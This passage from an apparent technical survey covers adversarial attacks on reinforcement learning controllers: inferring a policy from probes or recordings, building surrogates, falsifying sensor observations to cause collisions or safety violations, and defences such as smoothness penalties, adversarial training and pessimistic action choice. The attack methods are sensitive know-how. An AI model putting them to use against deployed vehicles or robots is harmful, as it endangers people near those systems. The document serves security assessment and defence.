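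A policy can pass every test and still be unsafe. If n random tests produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, random testing ran about 2,400 CARLA tests in 12 hours. Had none of them failed, the true rate could still have been one failure in 800 drives. This bound applies only to situations drawn at random in the same way as the tests, so it doesn't cover an attacker, who picks inputs that cause failures. A fuzzing campaign that finds no failures gives no such bound, because a fuzzer's tests aren't a random sample. A tester who gave the braking vehicle random errors of up to 7 m would have a 90% chance of seeing no collision in 1,000 drives, yet an attacker held to the same 7 m limit can cause one on every drive.

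Formal verification can either prove that a policy never violates a stated property or produce a counterexample. But most of the verification methods that Mazouni and colleagues review require the network's parameters, a formal model of the environment, or both, and a team fuzzing a black-box policy has neither.

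## Inferring the policy from probes and recordings

Policy inference uses pairs of observations and actions to work out how a policy behaves in general. Every test in a fuzzing campaign produces such pairs, including the tests the policy passes. The pairs can come from probes, where the attacker chooses the observation and sees the resulting action, or from recordings, where the attacker only watches. An attacker who can predict the policy's response to a false observation can test possible attacks in private, almost as if they had the policy's parameters.

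### Finding the braking threshold

The braking vehicle's policy has only one unknown number, the distance below which it brakes. Suppose a prober can present any distance from 0 to 100 m and see whether the vehicle brakes. The vehicle holds its speed at 50 m and at 25 m but brakes at 12.5 m, so the threshold lies between 12.5 m and 25 m. Each further probe at the midpoint halves the interval. After ten probes in total, the interval runs from 14.94 m to 15.04 m, a width of 100/2¹⁰ m, or just under 0.1 m.

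Random probing takes about 2,000 probes to narrow the threshold to a 0.1 m interval, while the halving search takes ten because it uses each answer to choose the next probe. If the prober draws n distances uniformly from the same range, the nearest one on each side of the threshold is about 100/n metres from it on average, so the gap between the two is about 200/n metres. Using earlier answers to choose the next probe is called active learning, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, traces how researchers came to treat copying models as an active learning problem.

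A bystander can't choose the readings, but every recorded stop shows one distance at which the vehicle held its speed and another, 1 m closer, at which it braked. The readings fall at slightly different distances on each drive, so further stops narrow the interval that contains the braking threshold. About 19 stops narrow it to 0.1 m on average, which is enough to identify the 15 m threshold, provided the film shows distances to within a few centimetres. Recordings do better than random probes because every drive passes through the threshold. However, if the threshold depended on speed, films of stops from 10 m/s wouldn't show where the vehicle brakes at 13 m/s.

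Knowing the threshold lets the attacker use fewer false readings but doesn't increase the harm. An attacker who can add up to 7 m to any reading, but doesn't know the threshold, can add 7 m to every reading from 100 m down to 9 m. That takes about 90 false readings and causes an impact at 4.5 m/s. An attacker who knows the threshold can cause the same impact with seven false readings, which leaves far fewer for anyone to notice.

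Probes also show which inputs don't affect a policy's actions. If the vehicle also had a temperature sensor, a prober could vary the temperature at several distances on either side of 15 m, see no change in the vehicle's actions, and disregard that sensor. Tests at a few distances don't prove that temperature never matters, since an input may affect actions only in rare situations.

### Why larger policies take more probes

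With more inputs, the threshold becomes a boundary that the prober has to trace. If the braking distance depended on speed, ten probes at each of 20 speeds would make 200. Five such extra inputs, each tested at 20 values, would take 10 × 20⁵, or 32 million. A simple boundary takes far fewer probes. If it were flat, the prober would need only one crossing point per input, which at ten probes each is about 282,000 for an Atari observation with 28,224 values. A network's boundary isn't flat, but an attacker needs to know only the parts near observations that occur in operation.

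The number of probes needed also depends on what each answer contains. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes a method that copies decision trees perfectly with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier method. Each answer includes a counterfactual, a similar input that would have changed the decision. If the braking vehicle supplied the nearest counterfactual, a single answer would reveal its threshold. Few control systems offer such explanations, but adding them could make a policy easier to infer.

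Random actions raise the cost because one answer is then only a sample. Suppose the policy brakes with probability p at some distance, and the prober repeats the same probe n times. The estimate of p has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A margin of 0.05 takes about 385 repeats in the worst case, when p = 0.5. Doing this at each of the ten halving steps would take about 3,850 probes. A prober can use fewer by repeating less at distances where the vehicle nearly always does the same thing. Someone with only recordings can't repeat a probe and has to pool similar observations.

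Probing with single readings can also miss behaviour that depends on memory. For example, if a vehicle brakes only after two successive readings of 15 m or less, a prober who resets it before every reading will never see it brake. The prober has to test sequences of readings, and with ten possible readings there are 100 sequences of length two and 10,000 of length four.

Automata learning methods model a system with memory as a machine with a limited number of internal states. The current state determines how the machine responds to the next input. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) describes the best-known algorithm, L*, which uses two kinds of query. A membership query returns the system's response to one sequence of inputs. Once the learner has enough responses to build a model, an equivalence query checks whether the model is right and, if it isn't, returns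 a sequence on which it fails.

No real system can answer the second question, so the learner has to search for a failing sequence by testing. Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues (2016), in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, give the cost of a standard method. If the model has n states, the real system may have up to m, and there are k possible inputs, the total length of the tests grows in the worst case like

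kˡ n³, where l = m − n + 1

With ten inputs, each extra hidden state the tester wants to rule out makes the tests ten times longer. *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* (2021), a study of network protocols, found that black-box learning needs many queries even for simple protocols, and that inspecting the program's memory substantially reduces the number. A policy's owner can inspect its memory this way, but an outsider usually can't.

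### Recovering a floor plan

A policy's actions can reveal facts about its training environment. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, observed this in a policy that had learned to cross a small grid world from an aerial picture. When they removed all the obstacles, the policy still took the same detour around where they had been. It had memorised the map and made little use of the picture.

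They then tried to recover 20 floor plans of 7 × 7 cells from policies that received the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, as a simple LiDAR would measure it. Their attacker could query the policy and already knew the reward function, the outer walls and some layout rules, such as that walls are one cell thick and that all free cells connect. The attack starts with random maps that obey these rules. It trains a policy on each map and counts the locations where this policy acts like the target policy. For the next generation, it keeps the best maps and makes new ones by combining pairs of the better maps and flipping a few cells at random.

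The attack got 95.83% of the cells right on average, or about 47 of the 49, when the policies revealed the probability of every action. It got 89.55% right with DQN policies, which revealed only the chosen action. Random search over maps got 68.55% and 61.31% right, respectively. Probabilities carry more information than single actions, but the two groups of policies were also trained with different algorithms, which may explain part of the gap.

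In a second test, the attacker had to identify which of several known environments a policy was trained in. The attacker ran the policy in each environment and compared its rewards with those of policies whose training environment was known. This method identified the correct road surface out of five in a racing simulator 94.3% of the time, and the correct build out of six for a simulated hopping robot 81.3% of the time.

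These worlds are small, and the attacker knew a lot in advance. Pan and colleagues expect a policy that has learned to navigate anywhere to leak much less, because its actions would depend on what it observes rather than on a memorised map. They didn't test this, but it is still a reason for a team that trains a robot in a client's building to train it on many floor plans.

### Surrogate policies

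Most attackers infer a policy mainly to build a surrogate for preparing attacks. A surrogate can resemble its target by earning a similar return or by choosing the same actions in the same situations. The second kind of resemblance, called fidelity, matters more to an attacker, because two policies can play a game equally well but respond quite differently to a false image. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that any figure for fidelity depends on the number of queries behind it.

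In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) measured how the number of recorded steps affects an attack. They attacked three Cart Pole policies, trained with DQN, PPO and A2C, a close relative of A3C. The attacker recorded 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps, including the rewards, and used them to begin training a surrogate, which then continued to learn in the attacker's own copy of the game. The attacker then used the fast gradient sign method to compute false observations that changed the surrogate's action, and presented them to the original policy. The table shows how often per 500-step episode these observations also changed the original policy's action.

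| Target | 5,000 recorded steps | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175.1 | 78.2 | 3.3 |
| A2C | 156.4 | 151.5 | 21.6 |
| PPO | 173.9 | 113.0 | 74.7 |

Fewer recordings made the attack less reliable, but by very different amounts against DQN and PPO. With 1,000 recorded steps, it almost stopped working against DQN but still succeeded on about 15% of steps against PPO. There is no comparison with random noise of the same size, so some of these successes may not be due to the surrogate.

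A second experiment used the surrogate's estimates of return to decide when to attack, and even 1,000 recorded steps were enough for this. About 6 to 11 well-timed wrong actions per episode removed nearly all of each target's return. However, Behzadan and Hsu assumed here that the attacker could always induce the wrong action. With 1,000 steps from the DQN policy, the attacker used 10.6 wrong actions per episode, while the first experiment suggests that only about three changes in 500 steps would have succeeded. A small set of recordings may therefore be enough to time an attack but not to induce the wrong actions.

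Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, added an earlier step, identifying the kind of algorithm that trained the target. They trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms, then trained a classifier to identify the algorithm from a sequence of 200 actions. In Cart Pole, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. The attacker then trains a surrogate with the same algorithm by generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the surrogate's behaviour from the target's. The surrogate trains until the second network can no longer tell them apart.

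For a PPO policy, the surrogate's action probabilities were almost the same as the target's on 97% of states (a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.05, where 0 means identical). A separate policy trained from scratch with the same algorithm differed from the target much more. Surrogates trained with the wrong algorithm rarely reached the target's reward.

In Pong, false images transferred better from a surrogate that shared the target's algorithm than from policies trained with other algorithms. But this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from copying the target and how much from knowing its algorithm, which alone had improved transfer in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A fair test would include a policy trained independently with the target's algorithm. The changes to the images were also large, at 0.15 of the brightness range, 150 times the smallest change that Huang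 and colleagues found harmful.

### Attackers who lack the environment

Both of these attackers could run the target's task themselves, which is easy with a public game but may be impossible with a private factory or network. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020) asked how much an attacker can achieve by eavesdropping alone. Their attacker can read and alter the images that reach an Atari policy but can't play the game, so it trains a proxy, a network that learns a related task from the intercepted data.

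The proxy's prediction target depends on which signals the attacker can observe. If the attacker sees images and actions, the proxy learns to predict the action. With images and rewards, it learns to predict the future return. With images alone, it learns to predict the next image, which depends on what the policy does. In each case, the attacker computes a change to the image that disrupts the proxy and hopes the same change disrupts the policy.

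Attacks built with proxies that predicted actions did about as much damage as attacks built with a surrogate trained in the game itself. Attacks using proxies that predicted returns generally needed larger changes to the image. Those using proxies that predicted the next image were weaker still, except in Breakout, where they roughly matched the rest. Inkawhich and colleagues had first hardened the target policies against random noise, so the damage can't be due to noise alone.

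A multi-step attack brought no clear gain over the one-step method. White-box attacks usually improve with more steps, but here the extra steps probably fitted the input change too closely to the proxy. An assessor who tests transferred attacks should therefore try weak methods as well as strong ones. The training procedure implies that each proxy used about five million recorded decisions. An eavesdropper on a busy link might collect that many, but a bystander wouldn't.

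An attacker who can query a policy but doesn't know which observations are realistic may send meaningless inputs, and learn little from the responses about how the policy behaves in operation. In their 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues describe a method called Stealthy Imitation, which gradually adjusts its queries towards the observations the policy normally receives. They add that there are still few extraction attacks on reinforcement learning policies compared with those on classifiers.

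### Why recordings need a supplement

Recordings alone can't guarantee that a copy is accurate everywhere. A policy could behave in any way at all in situations that nobody recorded. Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, state the attacker's goal as a limit ψ on the largest error over all states:

maxₛ ‖π̂(s) − π(s)‖ ≤ ψ

Here π is the real policy and π̂ is the copy. To meet this goal, the attacker must also know approximately what the reward is and how the system moves. Training normally stops at a policy that no small change to its parameters would improve, so the attacker lists all such policies in advance and uses the recordings to identify which one the owner has.

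This search has a theoretical guarantee, but it can't work at scale because it samples a grid that covers every parameter. Even ten values for each of 100 parameters would make 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. A practical attack that gives up the guarantee can still use knowledge of the task to fill the gaps between recordings.

### An attack from twenty recorded episodes

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack on policies trained with safe reinforcement learning. This method trains a policy to earn a high reward while keeping a separate count of safety violations, called the cost, below a limit. The attacker tries to raise the cost without ever querying the target. The only data from the target are 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying, with no labels showing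 what would have been unsafe. The attacker also needs a simulator of the same task and the task's ordinary reward.

The attack trains three networks. The first is a surrogate policy, which learns the task in the attacker's simulator. The second, the recovered constraint ĉ, learns to score observations from the safe recordings as −1 and those from the surrogate's own attempts as +1. The surrogate then trains further with a penalty for high scores, so it learns to avoid whatever the recorded policy avoided. There are two such rounds, each with only 6,000 simulated steps. The third network, f, learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.

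At each step of the attack, the attacker reads the true observation o and searches for the change δ, within the falsification budget, that maximises

ĉ(f(o, π̂(o + δ)))

The surrogate π̂ predicts how the target will respond to the false observation, f predicts where that action will lead, and ĉ scores how much the result would differ from the safe recordings. After 25 gradient steps, the attacker presents o + δ to the real policy.

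The table shows the average cost per episode at the largest budget for each task. Each step in violation adds at most 1 to the cost. An episode lasts up to 1,001 steps in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and up to 300 in the other tasks.

| Task | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 11.93 |
| CarCircle | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | 0.00 | 256.14 |
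| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 54.82 |

An owner who monitored only the reward could have missed this, because the reward hardly changed in MetaDrive, and in DroneRun it rose as the violations multiplied.

Fan and colleagues tested three budgets on each of the five tasks. In 12 of these 15 conditions, the attack caused more violations than every baseline with the same access to the target. In 7 of the 12, it also beat two attacks that used the target's own critics. The same-access baselines were all forms of random noise, which makes the result against them less impressive. A better comparison is with versions of the attack that used simple measures of distance from the recordings instead of the recovered constraint. The full attack beat the best of these in 9 of 12 conditions, so the constraint contributes to its success.

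Another experiment suggests that the attack is less reliable than the result of 12 out of 15 implies. Fan and colleagues repeated it on more policies, trained independently for the four tasks other than MetaDrive. The attack beat random noise in only 19 of 33 conditions when it used recordings of the target, and in 25 of 33 when it used recordings of a different safe policy for the same task. The median damage was practically the same (a ratio of 1.03). The attack evidently learns how safe policies behave in the task, rather than how one particular policy behaves. An owner who keeps all recordings secret is therefore still exposed if someone else publishes recordings of a safe policy for the same task.

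The attack also worked on a small real robot that drove around an indoor track, forcing it off the track in 17 of 19 runs. Two simpler attacks through the same surrogate did so in 10 of 25, and random changes of the same size never did. With the target's own gradients, the attack succeeded in all five runs, so lacking access to them made it only slightly less successful. But this attacker works inside the robot's software, changing the measured speed and turning rate and the 128 numbers into which another network compresses the camera image. Fan and colleagues didn't try to produce the same effect from outside, through the camera.

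### Whether fuzzing makes exploitation easier

Fuzzing a policy can make it easier to exploit, because an input that causes a crash is already an exploit if an attacker can reproduce it. Fuzzing might also help an attacker predict the policy in general, but the fuzzing studies don't test this. They count failures, and none of them measures how faithful a copy an attacker could build from the fuzzer's records.

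The closest direct measurement comes from ordinary software. Smetsers and colleagues used automata learning on programs from a public challenge and searched for failing sequences with standard tests and, separately, with inputs saved by a fuzzer. The table covers the three programs on which they ran their more efficient learning algorithm with both search methods. The error states are faults that the challenge's organisers planted.

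| Program | Search | States found | Error states found | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard tests | 25 | 19 of 29 | 7,342 |
| 1 | Fuzzing | 334 | 29 of 29 | 16,731 |
| 2 | Standard tests | 188 | 15 of 30 | 8,150,000 |
| 2 | Fuzzing | 2,985 | 24 of 30 | 412,340 |
| 4 | Standard tests | 21 | 1 of 23 | 51,700,000 |
| 4 | Fuzzing | 7,402 | 21 of 23 | 458,763 |

Fuzzing produced a much more complete model every time, and on two programs the learner also needed far fewer queries. That reduction is doubtful, though, because the query count leaves out a full day of fuzzing per program. On similar programs, the same fuzzer ran roughly 50 to 260 million tests a day, which would cancel the reduction. The gain in completeness is more convincing, because on program 4 the standard tests had used over 50 million queries and still missed nearly everything. On nine easier programs from the following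 year's challenge, however, fuzzing found nothing that the standard tests had missed.

This doesn't carry over directly to learned policies. The fuzzer was guided by code coverage, which is useless for a neural network, and the programs had separate internal states that a learner could list. A fuzzer designed to find crashes may also collect a poor sample for copying the policy. In the CARLA comparison by Kang and colleagues, the fuzzer that produced the most crashes found only two groups of behaviour, and a surrogate fitted to those runs might predict the policy's actions badly in other situations.

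The extraction studies support the narrower claim that well-chosen queries reveal more than random ones. A fuzzer that looked for changes of action instead of crashes would choose its queries this way. *Uses of Active and Passive Learning in Stateful Fuzzing* (2024) explains how a model inferred from queries or recordings can also guide a fuzzer through a system with memory.

A team can test whether fuzzing helps an attacker infer its own policy by fitting one surrogate to the fuzzer's records and another to the same number of steps from ordinary operation. It can then compare how well each surrogate predicts the policy on fresh observations and how many attacks transfer from each. Until someone publishes such a test, the claim that fuzzing helps attackers infer learned policies rests only on plausible argument.

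### When an attacker can skip inference

Many attackers don't need to infer the policy. If the parameters are public, or the product uses a published model with few changes, the attacker can compute false observations directly. If the attacker can erase a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, the vehicle will drive on under almost any policy. In the braking-vehicle case, the attacker who added 7 m to every reading did as much harm as the one who knew the threshold.

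An attacker can also craft false inputs against a separately trained model and use them on the target without inferring the target's policy, as Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did in their experiments. Inferring the policy helps mainly when the attacker can make only small changes or only a few changes, or wants to cause a specific action.

### What limits on queries and recordings achieve

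A limit on queries helps only if it is lower than the number the attacker needs. A limit of 100 would not protect the braking vehicle, since ten queries are enough. For a policy that takes in images, a limit of a few thousand might seriously hinder an attacker who relies on queries. Query limits do nothing against someone who buys the product and probes it at home, or who works from recordings, as Fan and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues suggest monitoring for suspicious queries as a possible defence, but admit that their own attack feeds the target only normal states, which leaves such monitoring little to detect.

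Returning only the chosen action, without probabilities or explanations, is an easy defence that forces the attacker to use more queries. In the floor-plan study, however, the attacker still recovered about 90% of the map from chosen actions alone.

Withholding recordings has had mixed results as a defence. Behzadan and Hsu found that cutting the recordings from 5,000 to 1,000 steps nearly stopped attacks on one policy but only halved them on another. Fan and colleagues' attack succeeded on most tasks with 6,000 steps, and they didn't try fewer. It could also use recordings of other policies, so withholding the target's own might not stop it. They also tested having the owner corrupt recordings before release, but this gave inconsistent protection.

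A defender can also make the recorded behaviour misleading. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, trained two policies for a 10 × 10 grid and picked one at random for each episode. Each policy reaches the goal by its own route, but a copy that mixes their moves wanders. The pair scored −15.27 on average, where the best possible score is −9. A copy fitted to a million recorded steps scored −45.18.

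This protection prevents a competitor from stealing a useful policy, but it may not stop an attacker who only wants to predict actions. The copy performs badly, yet it still reproduces the average of the two policies' action probabilities. An observer who watched the first few moves of an episode might also work out which policy was in use. Zhan and colleagues tested only copies without memory, which cannot use earlier moves in this way. The owner's trips also take about 70% more steps with the pair than with the best policy.

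## Training a policy to withstand bounded falsification

An owner who can't keep a policy's behaviour secret can try to make the policy harder to mislead. The usual approach is to fix a perturbation set B(s), such as every reading within 3 m of the true one, and train the policy to do well whichever observation from that set it receives. The policy then usually performs somewhat worse when readings are accurate, for reasons the braking vehicle example illustrates.

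### A longer braking distance

If the developers raise the vehicle's braking threshold from 15 m to 25 m, the vehicle can tolerate 15 m of added distance instead of 5 m. An attacker who adds 15 m to every reading delays braking until the obstacle is 10 m away, which is just enough distance for the vehicle to stop. But even without an attack, the vehicle now stops 15 m short of every obstacle instead of 5 m.

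Needless stops also become easier to cause. Suppose the vehicle often turns off at a junction with a wall 30 m ahead. To make it brake for the wall, an attacker now has to subtract only 5 m from the reading, instead of 15 m. In general, a threshold of T metres tolerates T − 10 m of added distance, and a false reduction of 30 − T m triggers the needless stop. These always add up to 20 m, so moving the threshold increases protection against one attack only by reducing protection against the other by the same amount.

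Driving more slowly improves both, because a vehicle at 5 m/s needs only 2.5 m to stop. However, every trip takes longer. Fan and colleagues found a similar effect in CarRun, a simulated task with a speed limit. Policies trained with a different algorithm drove more slowly and received rewards of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the usual policy. Under attack, they had no violations at budgets up to 0.10. At a budget of 0.20, their safety cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the usual policy.

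### How a change in actions limits the loss

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2020 paper introduced the state-adversarial MDP, proved a general link between how much false observations can change a policy's actions and how much they can reduce its return. They measure the change in actions by the total variation distance D, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. If a policy brakes with probability 0.90 on a true reading and 0.85 on a false one, and otherwise holds its speed, D is 0.05.

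False observations affect only the policy's choice of action, so a policy under attack behaves like a second policy in the same environment. Imagine running the two side by side from the same state. If their action distributions never differ by more than D, the runs can share their random draws so that they choose different actions with a probability of at most D per step. Counting from step 0, the chance that they have parted by step t is at most (t + 1)D. Until they part they earn the same rewards. Afterwards the rewards differ by at most 2R per step, where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. Adding up the discounted differences gives

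loss ≤ 2RD(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = 2RD/(1 − γ)²

Theorem 5 of the paper reaches almost the same limit by another route:

loss ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

Here D is the largest distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over all states s and all false observations ŝ in B(s). With γ = 0.99, the fraction is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, so the constant is 2 × 9,901 (about 19,800) times the largest reward.

The theorem's limit is very loose. With this discount factor, any return lies between −100R and 100R, so no attack can lower it by more than 200R, even without the theorem. The theorem tightens that limit only if D is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01, and below half that if rewards are never negative. For a deterministic policy that picks one action from a list, D is either 0 or 1. The braking vehicle with a budget of 5 m has a D of 1, so the theorem rules out no possible loss, although errors of up to 5 m do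 no harm.

This formula will give few useful policies a meaningful guarantee, but it helps in practice by identifying a quantity that developers can reduce during training without predicting the attacker's whole plan.

### Penalising sharp changes of action

Smoothness regularisation adds a term to the ordinary training objective that penalises such changes. For PPO policies, Zhang and colleagues set the penalty at each visited state to half the largest value that the maximal action difference attack could reach within B(s). Training therefore repeatedly finds the observation that such an attacker would choose and reduces its effect. For DQN policies, the penalty pushes the estimated return of the preferred action above that of every other action throughout B(s).

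Developers can look for the maximum with a gradient search, which may miss the worst observation, or with convex relaxation, which replaces each non-linear unit of the network with a simpler range that contains all its possible outputs. Convex relaxation gives an upper limit that holds for every observation in B(s), and takes a few times as much computation as running the network normally. With either method, Zhang and colleagues raise the budget gradually during training.

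The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes for PPO policies that control simulated walking robots. In each cell, the first figure is the reward without an attack and the second is under the most damaging of five attacks, which include Robust Sarsa and maximal action difference. "Attacks in training" means the developers falsified the observations in half the training steps but added no penalty.

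| Robot | Budget | Ordinary training | Smoothness penalty (search) | Attacks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 174 / 42 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | −11 / −12 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 234 / 98 |

In these tasks, the penalty helped even without an attacker, perhaps because it also makes training more stable. A stronger attack may still succeed, as PA-AD did against a policy trained with the same method.

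Smoothness is a good aim only where similar observations require similar actions. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested the smoothness penalty in a continuous grid world with gold to find and a bomb to avoid. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN policy scored 156.5 and a penalised one scored 20.8. They suspect this is partly because a false position in this world is usually another valid position, where a different action may be right.

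Suppose the braking vehicle instead brakes by 0.5 m/s² for every metre by which the reading falls below 25 m, up to the full 5 m/s² at 15 m. An error of 3 m then changes the braking by at most 1.5 m/s², whereas under the original rule it could change the braking from none to full. The gradual rule tolerates about 10 m of added distance, but so does an abrupt rule with a threshold of 20 m, so the protection against collisions comes from braking earlier, not from smoothness. A false reduction from 30 m to 20 m causes half braking instead of full braking, but the vehicle also responds slightly to smaller reductions that would not trigger the abrupt rule.

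### Training against an attacker

Adding attacks to the training data works well enough for image classifiers, but it can work badly for policies, as the last column of the table shows. A robot that keeps falling because of false observations earns little reward, so it learns little about walking.

A more careful method, from the 2021 follow-up paper by Zhang and colleagues, alternates between training an attacker against the current policy and training the policy against that attacker. The policy therefore trains against an attacker that plans ahead, which neither a smoothness penalty nor a one-step attack provides. Sun and Zheng accept that this can produce more robust policies but consider it far too computationally demanding for games with image inputs.

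Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance policies lose when trained against the strongest attacker in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. The table has the same layout as before, except that the second figure in each cell is the lowest reward under six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Robot | Budget | Ordinary training | Training against the strongest attacker |
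|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 |

The hardened Ant policy lost under 4% of its reward to the worst attack, but without an attack, its reward was 68% lower than the undefended policy's. Its average reward is higher than the undefended policy's only if attacks occur in more than about 44% of episodes.

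Li and colleagues argue that this loss is avoidable. In their version of the problem, the same policy is best with or without an attacker, but gradient training doesn't find it. The strongest attacker creates many mediocre local optima, and training gets stuck at one of them. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training, and they report that it consistently beats training against the strongest attacker.

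The theoretical part of this argument assumes that no false observation in B(s) would change which action is best. This is reasonable for invisible changes to a picture, but it fails for the braking vehicle, because the best action at the false reading of 20 m differs from the best action at the true distance of 15 m. No training method can remove such a conflict.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the attacker's strength, but separately for each situation. Its example is a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. The robot can recover from almost any false observation in an open field, but the same falsification on the bridge makes the crossing impossible, so the robot learns nothing from trying. An attack of fixed strength is therefore too weak in the field or too strong on the bridge.

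Their attacker must leave a fraction α of the endangered return within reach of a policy that has adapted to the attack:

Q(attack) ≥ Q(worst) + α[Q(no attack) − Q(worst)]

If the best achievable return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, α = 0.3 means that a return of at least 44 must remain possible. A second network estimates the return for each attack strength, and the training program uses these estimates to choose the strength. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α gave policies that withstood a wide range of attack strengths and kept their ordinary performance. These policies did better than those trained at fixed or random strengths. A real attacker won't limit the attack in this way, so an assessor still has to test the finished policy at full strength.

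### Both methods against the attack from recordings

Fan and colleagues directly compared regularisation and adversarial training using their attack, which needs only recordings of safe behaviour. They tested six hardened policies on each of three tasks and retrained the attacker's models for each policy. The table shows the average safety cost per episode at a budget of 0.10, so lower is better.

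| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against attacks that maximise reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Against attacks that maximise safety cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty, basic variant | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness penalty, second variant | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness penalty, third variant | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

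The smoothness penalty reduced the cost in every case that Fan and colleagues counted. Adversarial training helped somewhat in CarCircle and hardly at all in DroneCircle on average, and it made the DroneRun policies much worse than ordinarily trained ones. Each cell has only one policy, so some of these differences may be due to luck in training, but the contrast between the two methods is consistent.

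In DroneRun, regularisation lowered the reward earned without an attack from 1,137 for the ordinary policy to 553. Fan and colleagues excluded the third variant because it earned almost nothing, and a drone that barely flies commits few violations however robust its policy is.

### Choosing for the worst state behind an observation

The methods described so far train a policy to give nearly the same answer to true and false observations. Pessimistic methods instead consider the several true states that could have produced an observation. Some, such as WocaR-RL, use pessimism only during training. They estimate the lowest return an attacker could force and train the policy to raise it, which avoids the computation needed to train a separate attacker.

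Sun and Zheng also apply pessimism when the policy acts. Given an observation, their policy looks up the value of each action in every state that could lie behind it, notes the lowest value, and picks the action whose lowest value is highest:

a = argmax over a of min over s in M of Q(s, a)

M is the set of possible true states. For the braking vehicle with a budget of 7 m, a reading of 17 m means the obstacle may be only 10 m away, so the vehicle brakes. The rule sets the braking threshold at 17 m, and the vehicle normally stops 7 m short instead of 5 m.

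Earlier observations can shrink M. Suppose the vehicle's sensor reads 27 m, so the obstacle is between 20 m and 34 m away. After the vehicle has moved 1 m, the range is 19 m to 33 m. If the next reading is 15 m, that reading alone puts the obstacle between 8 m and 22 m away. Only distances from 19 m to 22 m fit both readings, so the vehicle does not need to brake. This works only if the vehicle's own movement is known and the attacker stays within the assumed budget. An attacker who exceeds it can make the vehicle rule out the true distance.

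In Sun and Zheng's grid world, combining pessimistic choice with the history earned 176 under an attack with a budget of 0.5. Pessimistic choice alone earned −71, and the history alone earned 46. For Atari images, they replaced the history with a diffusion model that cleans each image before the policy uses it. In Pong, under PA-AD with a budget of 15/255, this policy scored 19.3, while a smoothness-trained policy scored −20. Most of the 19.3 came from the cleaning, since the policy scored 18.8 without pessimistic choice. Without an attack, the full method scored 19.9, slightly below the maximum of 21.

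In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested whether the protection comes from pessimistic training or from choosing actions pessimistically at run time. If training were enough, the finished policy could skip the search through possible states. They used a 5 × 5 grid in which each step subtracts 1 from the return, gold adds 10, a bomb subtracts 10, and the attacker may report the true cell or a neighbouring one. They trained 500 policies of each kind and tested each with both ways of choosing actions. The last column shows the average, over policies, of each policy's lowest return across 21 trained attackers and the case without an attack.

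| Learned values | Choice of action | No attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 7 | −969 |
| Ordinary updates on data collected under attack | Ordinary | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary updates on data collected under attack | Pessimistic | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | −687 | −744 |

Pessimistic training did not help unless the policy also chose its actions pessimistically, and collecting the training data under attack helped very little. But even without an attacker, the fully pessimistic policy wandered until the 1,000-step limit in about 70% of episodes, because it usually seemed possible that the agent was in a cell next to a bomb. Of the 500 policies, 268 performed worst when there was no attack.

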